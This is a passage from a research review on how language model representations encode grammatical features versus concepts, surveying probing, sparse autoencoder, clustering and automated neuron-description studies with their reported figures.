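# Linguistic Features and Linguistic Concepts in Neural Network Representations

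## What separates a linguistic feature from a concept

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for a token at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. These numbers result from training, not human choice, and most of them mean nothing to a human reader individually. But researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, have found ways to recover information from them that people have names for.

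A linguistic feature is a property of language itself that linguists annotate in words and sentences, such as part of speech, grammatical number, tense or voice. A concept (short for linguistic concept) is part of what language describes. It is a category or item of general knowledge that people can understand and that stays the same when its wording changes, such as Texas, ambition or a favourable opinion.

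The difference between a linguistic feature and a concept matters when explaining a model's output. To choose "were" over "was" after "the nurses", a model has to use the fact that the subject is plural, and knowledge about hospitals doesn't help. Completing "Lisbon is the capital of" with "Portugal" requires a geographical fact that grammar doesn't supply.

### One sentence, annotated

Take the sentence "The nurses were praised in Lisbon." A linguist and a reader with ordinary general knowledge would mark it up differently.

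| Word | Linguistic features | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The | determiner, definite | |
| nurses | noun, plural, subject of the sentence, animate | hospital work, care of the sick |
| were | auxiliary verb, past tense, plural | |
| praised | verb, past participle; together with "were", passive voice | approval |
| in | preposition | |
| Lisbon | proper noun, singular | Portugal, capital cities |

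The labels in the middle column come from a closed list that linguists agree on and apply to every sentence. The right-hand column could be extended indefinitely, since one reader might add gratitude and another an epidemic.

Linguistic features and concepts both differ from surface form, the exact characters on the page, such as a capital L, a final "s" or the "ed" in "praised". Surface form often matches grammar, but not always. "Sung" is a past participle without "ed", and "hundred" ends in "ed" but isn't a verb. An experiment on grammar therefore has to rule out that the model responds only to the letters.

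Languages also differ in which features they mark. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) contrasts Latin with Vietnamese. Latin nouns change form for gender, number and case, and Latin verbs change for person, number, tense, mood and voice. Vietnamese words do not change form for any of these features, but the language conveys at least some of the same information through separate words and a rigid word order.

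### Two working tests

A paraphrase or translation changes a sentence's grammar but keeps its concepts. For example, "The nurses were praised in Lisbon" can become "Someone in Lisbon praised the nurses", which is active and makes the nurses the object. "The nursing staff won praise in Lisbon" replaces the plural noun with a singular one. The Portuguese "As enfermeiras foram elogiadas em Lisboa" adds feminine gender, which the English sentence does not mark. All three versions keep the concepts of hospital work, approval and Lisbon.

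Replacing the content words in a sentence while keeping its structure changes the concepts but preserves the grammatical features. "The pilots were blamed in Chicago" has the same parts of speech in the same order as the original, and the same plural, past tense and passive, but it contains none of the concepts in the table.

Neither test is fully reliable. Two sentences can have the same sequence of parts of speech but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" modifies "ate", whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" modifies "the twist". Translation preserves any feature that both languages mark. In the Portuguese version, the nurses are still plural and the praise is still in the past tense. A property that survives translation may therefore be a concept or a widely shared piece of grammar, and only a paraphrase that deliberately changes the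 grammar can distinguish the two.

### Why semantics falls on both sides

Semantics, the study of meaning, makes the boundary harder to draw. In "Someone in Lisbon praised the nurses" the nurses are no longer the subject, but they still receive the praise and are still animate. Semantic role and animacy both stay the same when the sentence is reworded, as a concept should. Linguists still annotate them because grammar depends on them. Verbs restrict which subjects and objects they can take, and a sentence that breaks those restrictions sounds wrong in a way that a merely surprising sentence does not. Where nurses work and which country Lisbon is in are general knowledge, and no comparable restriction in English depends on them.

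*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) uses sentence pairs that fall on either side of this divide. "The laptop bought the teacher" is impossible because the verb requires an animate buyer, while "The boy tutored the nanny" is merely unlikely, and seeing why takes some knowledge of boys and nannies. Five models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), almost always assigned a higher probability to possible events than to impossible ones. They assigned a higher probability to likely events than to unlikely ones less consistently, though still above chance. The scores generalised well from active to passive sentences but less well to synonyms, as when "The instructor purchased the computer" replaced "The teacher bought the laptop", so the models' knowledge of events was still partly tied to particular words.

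### Looking inside a model

The two tests apply to sentences, so applying them to a model requires a way to examine its representations. The most common is a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers run annotated sentences through the model, save the representations at one layer and train the probe to predict a label such as "plural" from them. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the model encodes grammatical number at that layer. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, warn that a probe may memorise its task. Even if it hasn't, its success doesn't show that the model uses the property when it generates text.

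Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires intervening in its computation. In ablation, researchers remove a component or the information it carries, often by replacing its activation (the value it takes on a given input) with an average, and record what changes. In steering, they set an activation to a chosen value, sometimes far above its normal range, and check whether the model's text changes as expected.

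Probes find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a representation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)·*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)·*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f*(*x*) gives the strength of that direction in *x*. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the *f* values, and the second penalty pushes almost all of them to zero for any one token. A single unit of the autoencoder, together with its direction, is called a latent. People or other language models then name a latent based on the text on which it is active.

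The best-known latent responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It is number 31,164,353 of about 34 million in the largest SAE from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then an Anthropic production model. Roughly 65 percent of that SAE's latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The bridge latent passes the translation test. Anthropic reported that it also responds to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Steering gave another kind of evidence, as Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge when Anthropic turned the latent up.

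The name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the latent's strongest activations. The latent also activates, more weakly, on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming latents after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge.

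### The two tests inside a model

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) is the most direct application of both tests to one model. It uses DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and about 2,000 short English sentences. For the word swap, it uses sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For the other test, it uses an English paraphrase of every sentence and translations into six languages.

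Averaging the representations of sentences that share a grammatical pattern should cancel their different meanings and leave the pattern, while averaging the representations of a sentence's translations should cancel the wording and leave the meaning. Acevedo and colleagues then removed the component along each average from the original sentence's representation by computing *x* − (*x*·*s* / |*s*|²) *s*, where *x* is the sentence's representation and *s* is the average. As a control, they did the same with averages computed for other sentences.

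Two probes measured the effect. One is a classifier that predicts a sentence's part-of-speech pattern. The other counts how often the true paraphrase is among the three nearest candidates. The table gives the best score at any layer.

| Average taken out | Pattern named correctly | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| same pattern | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| translations | 0.85 | 0.66 |
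| a different pattern (control) | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| another sentence's translations (control) | 0.85 | 0.83 |

By these figures, grammar and meaning separate well. The separation was less clear when Acevedo and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours of each sentence with those of its paraphrase. Removing the grammatical pattern then made paraphrases less similar, especially in the central layers, while removing the meaning barely changed the similarity of sentences with the same pattern. They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb. The separation is also far from a full account of the model. Together, the two averages covered at most about 40 percent of a representation's squared length in the central layers, and no sentence was longer than ten words. The researchers did not intervene while the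 model was generating text, so their results concern what DeepSeek-V3 encodes, not whether it uses that information to generate text.

Translation is a weak test inside models as well. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and looked for the latents that most influence probes for number, gender, tense and similar features across 23 languages. Of the 32 most influential latents for each language and feature, up to half were shared between languages. One latent ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Ablating every latent shared by at least two languages reduced the average performance of the Llama probes to 61 percent, close to chance.

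A latent for the plural can be as independent of language as the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. To tell grammar from concept in such a case, an experimenter has to keep the language fixed and vary the number, for example by changing "nurse" to "nurses".

### Conflicting vocabulary

Papers often use the words "feature" and "concept" interchangeably. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines concepts as variables that stand for semantic attributes, "e.g., tense, plurality, sentiment, syntactic role, or topic". Linguists would annotate tense, plurality and syntactic role as grammar. Sajjad and colleagues apply "concept" to words ending in "ed", gerunds and names of cities, so the term covers surface form, grammar and general knowledge. Brinkmann and colleagues call number, gender and tense "grammatical concepts". *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), a study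 of word clusters, refers to "human-defined linguistic concepts" where a linguist would expect morphology and syntax.

The word "feature" is even more ambiguous. In linguistics, it can mean a property of a word, such as being plural. Templeton and colleagues use "features" for the units of an SAE, and Sajjad and colleagues note that others use it for single neurons. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining models, defines concepts as "interpretable computational features used by the model".

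*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the philosophy of interpretability, attributes much of the confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries the information, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what the information is about. A latent is a vehicle, while plural number and the Golden Gate Bridge are contents. A paper that reports a "feature" in the SAE sense has identified a vehicle, and the reader still has to ask whether its content is grammatical or conceptual. Calling the unit a "latent" leaves "feature" free for its linguistic sense.

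### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) draws a related distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. It includes knowing which strings could be words, how words combine, and why the verb in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" must be "are" rather than "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, and an understanding of the situation and social context.

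The case for separating linguistic features from concepts is based on evidence from the human brain. Imaging studies find a network of areas that responds to sentences but not to arithmetic, logic or music. People with severe aphasia, who have lost almost all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

The distinction between formal and functional competence is different from the one between linguistic features and concepts. Competence is an ability, which shows in behaviour, whereas features and concepts are kinds of content that a representation may encode. A model can encode the plural and still get agreement wrong. The boundaries also fall in different places. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way they combine, as part of formal competence, and assign only general conceptual knowledge, the kind a person also needs to make sense of a picture,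 to functional competence. Knowing that a rose is a flower therefore belongs to formal competence, although "flower" qualifies as a concept on both of the tests above.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the distinction inside five models with two to eight billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, including verb agreement and completing "Roses are a type of", and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connected components that on its own recovers at least 85 percent of the model's performance. Two formal circuits shared a median of 15 percent of their combined connections, compared with 11 percent for a formal and a functional circuit. The low overlap between formal circuits is evidence against a single module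 for grammar, which should make them largely coincide.

A second comparison supported the distinction more. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the model's performance it recovered, on a scale where 1 is all of it. The median was 0.11 from one formal task to another and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. All these scores are low, so they support at most a loose similarity among formal circuits.

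*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction between formal and functional competence still needs justifying, and that separate brain mechanisms in adults would not show that language and thought develop separately. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, accept the terms but argue that next-word prediction already gives models more than the rules of a language. The definitions do not depend on how well models perform, but the original judgment that their functional competence was patchy is now dated. By 2025, Hanna and colleagues noted that further training had markedly improved models' reasoning.

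### A line or a spectrum

Researchers disagree about whether the boundary between linguistic features and concepts exists in the models or only in the minds of the people studying them. Bau Lab's course notes, *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, treat the boundary as real, describing words as surface phenomena and concepts as invariants, "the stable structures that persist across linguistic transformations". The figures from DeepSeek-V3 fit that view reasonably well, as does the finding in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) that models' encoding of grammatical features settles before their encoding of conceptual ones.

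The opposing view is that linguistic features and concepts differ only in their degree of abstraction. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, place everything a model learns to represent on "a wide spectrum of abstraction", which runs from words starting with "anti-" through direct objects to the names of capital cities. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) similarly cites evidence that models represent concepts at several levels of abstraction. This view seems to describe accurately what researchers find when they inspect latents. It is a weaker objection to the two tests, because they do not measure abstraction. For example, "direct object" is a highly abstract category, but changing a sentence from active to passive still removes the direct object.

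*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against a sharp line between features and concepts. The study examined words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and split their representations in six models into a part for the word, a part for the grammatical class and a remainder specific to the combination. The word and class parts were almost independent, since removing the direction for class left more than 99 percent of the word's part intact. The remainder overlapped with both. With the word's part and the shared difference between nouns and verbs removed, a probe could still tell the noun "walk" from the verb "walk" with up to 94 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This bears on concepts only indirectly, because the study contrasts word forms with grammatical classes, but it shows that a model can encode part of its grammar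 word by word.

Tense shows how close a linguistic feature and a concept can be. The past tense is a verb form, and past time is a concept that "yesterday" also expresses. They usually occur together, so a latent that responds to "The nurses won praise yesterday" could be tracking either. A sentence in the historical present, such as "It is 1974, and the crowd in Lisbon praises the nurses", separates them because it describes a past event in the present tense.

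## Word groups found in BERT without a list of labels

Probes depend on existing labels, so they would miss any way of sorting words that no linguist had thought of. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) instead used an algorithm to sort BERT's representations into groups, and only then looked for what the words in each group had in common.

The 2022 results are still useful as early evidence of how far a model's own groupings follow grammar, though researchers now mostly study much larger models than BERT and use other methods. The study calls its groups "latent concepts" and counts any meaningful group of words as a concept, including first-person singular verbs and words that begin with "anti". "Cluster" is a safer name because it leaves open whether the members share a linguistic feature, a concept or only a spelling.

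### How the clustering works

Dalvi and colleagues ran 250,000 sentences from a news corpus through BERT and saved the vector for each occurrence of a word at each of the twelve layers. When BERT split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors. Each occurrence has its own vector, so one word can end up in several clusters. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which reuses the procedure to explain models' predictions, gives separate clusters for different facets of the word "trump".

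The clustering is hierarchical. Each occurrence starts as a cluster of one, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total variance within clusters. For clusters *A* and *B*, with *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ members and mean vectors *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ, the increase is

(*n*ₐ · *n*ᵦ) / (*n*ₐ + *n*ᵦ) · |*m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ|²

Clusters that are small and close together merge first. Dalvi and colleagues stopped merging at 1,000 clusters per layer. The order of the merges also gives a hierarchy, in which a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones can merge into one larger cluster.

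This kind of clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors, so the researchers cut five million tokens to about 210,000. They dropped words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words (those in small, fixed classes, such as determiners and prepositions). This removed many of the words that serve grammatical functions in English and probably left names over-represented, so the results describe how BERT groups fairly rare content words.

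### The matching rule

Naming clusters by hand is slow, so *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, by largely the same team, automated the naming and applied it to seven models. The labels cover surface form (capital letters, suffixes and other letter sequences), grammar (part of speech and phrase structure) and meaning. The labels for meaning come from a set of semantic tags, the dictionary database WordNet, and LIWC, a collection of word lists for psychological categories.

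A cluster matches a label if at least 90 percent of its words carry that label:

(words in the cluster with the label) / (all words in the cluster) ≥ 0.9

The paper's formula divides by the number of words with the label, but the text and examples apply the threshold to the cluster.

Suppose a cluster contains Berlin, Hamburg, Munich, Cologne, Dresden, Leipzig, Bremen, Stuttgart, Bavaria and the adjective German.

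| Label | Words that carry it | Share | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial capital | all ten | 100% | yes |
| proper noun, singular | all except "German" | 90% | yes |
| geopolitical entity (semantic tag) | all except "German" | 90% | yes |
| ends in "en" | Dresden, Bremen | 20% | no |

If "Bavarian" replaces "Bavaria", the shares for proper nouns and geopolitical entities fall to 80 percent, and only the capital letter still matches. The cluster is still just as clearly about Germany. A reader would notice that first, but none of the four labels covers it. Dalvi and colleagues found a real cluster of places in Germany in BERT.

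### Coverage in seven models

The table gives the percentage of clusters that match, averaged over each model's layers. "Merged" means the team combined fine tags into broader ones, such as a single verb tag for all verb forms.

| Model | Any label | Any label, merged | Part of speech | Part of speech, merged | Semantic tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, with capitals | 47.2 | 61.5 | 13 | 42 | 7 |
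| BERT, without capitals | 50.4 | 63.6 | 16 | 43 | 9 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 77.7 | 26 | 53 | 16 |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 72.4 | 81.0 | 24 | 47 | 11 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 | 18 | 43 | 10 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 | 17 | 42 | 9 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 | 17 | 39 | 10 |

About 7 to 11 percent of clusters match a casing label, 11 to 21 percent match a WordNet category, and 5 to 16 percent match a LIWC category. The share that matches a suffix varies most, from 1 percent in the cased BERT model to 25 percent in XLM-R. A cluster can match several labels, so the shares do not add up to the total.

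The increase after merging is the clearest result about grammar. These models group nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs far more often than they separate the past tense from the participle. Clusters match phrase structure less often, with at most 7 percent matching one set of syntactic labels and 14 percent another.

The high totals for the two multilingual models are harder to interpret. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* suggests that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties. But it reports that these models also cut words into smaller pieces, which produces many clusters based on shared letters. Up to 48 percent of a model's clusters match a letter sequence, which may have nothing to do with grammar. A higher total also doesn't mean that a model performs better, since XLNet has the lowest total but outperforms BERT on a standard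 set of language tasks.

Clusters based on letter sequences are most common in BERT's first layers, while clusters that match part of speech, semantic tags or phrase structure are most common around layers 8 to 10. Clusters that match casing follow the same pattern as part of speech because more than 98 percent of them consist of named entities. In BERT's last layer, Dalvi and colleagues matched 30 percent of clusters to a part of speech, 23 percent to casing and 2 percent to letter sequences. The mix of clusters changes much less with depth in ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer.

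WordNet and LIWC matches are also most common in the early layers. This may be because both assign categories to a word regardless of its sentence, and the earliest representations contain little or no information about the sentence. Part-of-speech tags depend on context, so they match better once the model has added information from the surrounding words. This explanation is simpler than supposing that models learn concepts before grammar.

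### Clusters with no grammatical label

Some clusters in BERT cut across grammatical categories or subdivide them. A part-of-speech tagger gives every number the same tag, but BERT's last layer has one cluster of decimals in percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6%", and a sibling cluster of decimals in sums of money. Another cluster contains years from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Animals fall into land, sea and flying groups.

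Another cluster suggests a gender stereotype. It groups "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff finding errors in disability benefits, though nothing in that sentence indicates a woman.

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences where the words occurred. They judged 243 of the clusters (87.1 percent) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still form a meaningful group if combined with their sibling clusters. The resulting list has 174 labels: 152 for semantics, 11 for surface form, 10 for morphology and one for syntax.

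Part of the apparent heavy imbalance towards concepts in those counts comes from the procedure. Annotators were told to consider semantics before syntax when naming a cluster. Topics also far outnumber parts of speech, so 152 semantic labels don't mean that 152 out of 174 clusters are semantic. The reported agreement on whether a cluster is meaningful (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect) compares each annotator with the consolidated answers, so agreement among the annotators themselves may have been lower.

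Many clusters received several labels. Dalvi and colleagues call these clusters multi-faceted, meaning that their words share more than one property. One such cluster contains hyphenated adjectives that end in "-year-old" and refer to age, such as "24-year-old". These words share a surface form, a grammatical role and a concept, so it is impossible to tell from the cluster alone which property brought them together. Age would be the better explanation if the cluster also contained "teenage" and "elderly", while hyphenation or part of speech would be better if it contained "three-bedroom".

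### What a cluster is evidence of

A cluster that matches no label may be a concept missing from the list. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) points out that mapping clusters to a resource like WordNet overlooks categories that have no common name, such as birds that can both swim and hunt.

Other unmatched clusters mix words with different labels. One contains past tenses, present tenses and gerunds of verbs with similar meanings. No single verb tag covers 90 percent of its words, but the broader label "verb" does. For the BERT model with capitals, 13 percent of clusters match one part-of-speech tag, another 11 percent need two tags and another 14 percent need three. Allowing more tags makes a match easier, so these extra matches are weaker evidence that BERT tracks those categories.

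Some clusters may exist only because the algorithm stops at 1,000 clusters, whether or not the vectors form 1,000 natural groups. Two standard methods for choosing the number gave no usable answer, since one found no best value and the other gave ten. The researchers settled on 1,000 by trial. They repeated the analysis with 600 clusters, and separately with a different sample of words, and the trends across layers were largely unchanged. Those trends therefore do not depend on the exact number of clusters, though individual clusters might.

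Matches can also be accidental. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* warns that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" would automatically match "adjective". If half the words in a sample were nouns, two words drawn at random would both be nouns a quarter of the time, but the chance of at least nine nouns in ten random words is about 1 percent. A match with a larger cluster is therefore much better evidence, provided the cluster contains different words rather than repeats of a few.

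Even a large and coherent cluster shows only what BERT encodes. Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT groups personal names by region, and warned that a loan approval system should not rely on an applicant's name. The warning is sensible, but the cluster does not show that such a system would rely on the name, and testing that would require ablation.

### Descriptions written by another model

Clustering has largely given way to methods that take a unit inside the network and have another language model describe it in free text. The unit may be a neuron, which produces one number for each token, or an SAE latent. Feldhus and Kopf trace the approach to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. A second model received only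 the description and some new text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, and only about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8 out of a possible 1.

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted SAE latents from a one-layer model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and researchers soon applied the same kind of description to latents. Free text needs no fixed list of labels, so a describer could write "places in Germany" where the matching rule would return "proper noun". It also has no fixed threshold, which makes the result harder to check. A low score may mean the description is wrong or the second model is bad at predicting activations.

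Feldhus and Kopf distinguish between tests on a unit's inputs and tests on its effects. An input test checks whether the unit responds more to text that fits the unit's description than to other text. An output test uses steering to check whether the model's predictions change as the description implies. They consider output tests the most rigorous, but most automatic scores are still correlational.

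Feldhus and Kopf also ask whether describers favour simple categories, such as city names, and miss relations such as subject-verb agreement. If they do, automatic descriptions would make a model look richer in concepts and poorer in grammar than it is. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) concerns a related weakness, that one description can fit many latents. *DECODE* (2026) presents a visual tool that lets people diagnose such failures themselves.

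Natural language autoencoders, a more recent method, describe a whole activation rather than a single unit. One adapted copy of the model turns the activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

### Units with several meanings

A single description is misleading when a unit responds to several unrelated things, a property known as polysemanticity. SAEs are one way to address this, since each latent should have a narrower meaning than a neuron. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) instead give each unit five descriptions in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. PRISM clusters the texts that activate one unit, whereas Dalvi and colleagues clustered the representations of many words.

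For each unit, PRISM collects 1,000 passages from the 1 percent with the highest average activation. A separate model turns each passage into a vector, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a description of each cluster based on the 20 passages that activate the unit most, with the most strongly activating words marked. The unit probably has one meaning if the five descriptions are similar, and is probably polysemantic if they differ.

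PRISM's descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron, which OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning, include quantities, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. "Indefinite article" is a linguistic feature and "personal experience" is a concept, so if the descriptions are right, neither label covers everything the neuron responds to. But PRISM sorts whole passages, so it may separate them by topic even when the neuron responds to the same small word in all of them. A neuron for a grammatical property could then appear to represent several concepts.

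To test the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues generated text to fit each one and measured how well the unit's activation distinguished that text from ordinary text. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons | Score |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's single description | 0.64 |
| descriptions taken from other neurons, best of five | 0.65 |
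| descriptions taken from other neurons, average of five | 0.52 |

Comparing 0.85 with 0.64 overstates PRISM's advantage, because PRISM is scored on the best of five descriptions and OpenAI's method produces only one. Even descriptions of other neurons reach 0.65 when only the best of five counts. Comparing 0.85 with that 0.65 is fairer, and still supports the claim that PRISM's descriptions capture something real about these neurons. The evidence is much weaker for SAE latents, where the best of five scored 0.57 in GPT-2 Small and 0.54 in a Gemma model, little better than chance. The check against human judgment was also small, with one co-author labelling six units.

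In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether neurons are as polysemantic as the field had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers had misread the classic examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) sorts each neuron's activity into modes according to the computation it takes part in. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), most neurons have only one mode, but a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces circuits through neurons without an SAE. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objects that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged.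 The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Part of the disagreement depends on whether a description covers what activates a neuron or what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it seems to mix two unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The two uses share this word rather than a concept, and the neuron's automatic description doesn't mention it.

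## Grammar and general knowledge measured in the same models

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* measures grammar and general knowledge on a common scale by running the same test on both in six models. Clusters and neuron descriptions show what a model encodes, but they do not provide such a scale. The approach comes from brain research, where scientists train a classifier on neural activity to identify what a person is seeing or hearing. The paper applies it to the layers of a language model instead.

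### Sixteen tasks and one probe

The test uses minimal pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence that differ only in the property being tested. In the grammatical pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", the second sentence has the wrong verb form. In the conceptual pair "A whisk adds air to a mixture" and "A cup adds air to a mixture", both sentences are grammatical and have the same parts of speech, so recognizing that the second is false requires some knowledge of kitchen tools.

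The grammatical pairs come from BLiMP, which has 67,000 English pairs covering twelve phenomena. The conceptual pairs come from COMPS, which has 49,340 pairs built from 521 things and 3,592 properties. The four COMPS tasks differ in how the thing that lacks a property relates to the thing that has it.

| Level | What the four tasks cover | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | three kinds of agreement, irregular forms | The cats annoy Tim. | The cats annoys Tim. |
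| Syntax | which objects a verb takes, omitted words, question words and the limits on moving them | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? |
| Syntax-semantics interface | quantifiers, words such as "ever", pronouns, phrases such as "bound to" | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Conceptual knowledge | a wrong thing related by category, by properties or by co-occurrence, or chosen at random | A whisk adds air to a mixture. | A cup adds air to a mixture. |

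The six models are Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, which their developers trained further to follow requests. For every sentence, the researchers saved the last token's representation at each layer, since that token comes after all the others and its representation can reflect them. They trained a linear probe to label single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable, and tested it on sentences not used in training. They scored the probe by F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

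A probe can score above zero by guessing, so the researchers also trained one on random vectors and corrected for its score:

corrected score = (*F* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*F* is the score on the model's representations, and *R* is the score on random vectors. If *F* is 0.9 and *R* is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.8.

This probe detects whether a sentence breaks a rule, in the grammatical tasks, or makes a false statement, in the conceptual tasks. It does not predict labels such as "plural" or "kitchen tool".

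### Scores by layer and by task

Scores rose over the first layers and then levelled off. By the last layer, the grammatical scores were often close to 1, and the conceptual scores were clearly lower in all six models. To compare when the two kinds of scores levelled off, the researchers found each task's saturation layer, the first layer at which its score reached 95 percent of its peak. This layer generally came later for conceptual knowledge than for grammar.

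They also tested the models without looking inside them. One method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, and the other asks the model in a prompt which sentence is acceptable. Prompting gave the lowest scores. The probe scored higher than the probability method on grammar, but the two were about equal on concepts. This comparison is rough because random guessing scores 50 percent on the probability method and about zero on the corrected probe score.

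Instruction tuning barely changed the probe's scores at any layer, but it changed how well the models answered prompts about grammar. This suggests that tuning affected the models' answers more than the grammatical information they encode.

Llama 3 scored about the same as Llama 2 on grammar but better on concepts, especially in the early layers. Its concept scores also leveled off after fewer layers. Grammar scores had little room left to improve. All six models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap may be different in current models.

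The researchers also translated COMPS into Chinese and German, and native speakers corrected the translations. Grammar scored higher than concepts in all three languages. Higher grammatical scores tended to come with higher conceptual scores (*R*² = 0.48), and the researchers suggest that meaning in these models may depend on form. But the correlation comes from three base models in three languages, and the amount of training text could explain it equally well. All three models were trained on little German and did poorly on it. The Llama models were trained on somewhat more Chinese, and they encoded its grammar well but its concepts poorly. The researchers conclude from this that grammar takes less data to learn.

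### Where sentences with the same grammar or meaning come together

The COMPS pairs test whether a model detects a falsehood, while Acevedo and colleagues measured whether sentences with the same grammar, or the same meaning, have similar representations. To see what the similarity depends on, they removed from each sentence's representation only the component in the direction of its average, described earlier.

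Subtracting the whole average would be simpler but misleading. If neither a sentence *x* nor its paraphrase *p* has much in common with the average *s*, then *x* − *s* and *p* − *s* look alike only because both contain −*s*. Acevedo and colleagues saw this in the early layers when they subtracted the representation of a Spanish translation.

The similarity measure compares neighbours. Each of *N* original sentences has a partner, either a paraphrase or an unrelated sentence with the same pattern. If two originals are nearest neighbours, their partners should also be close to each other.

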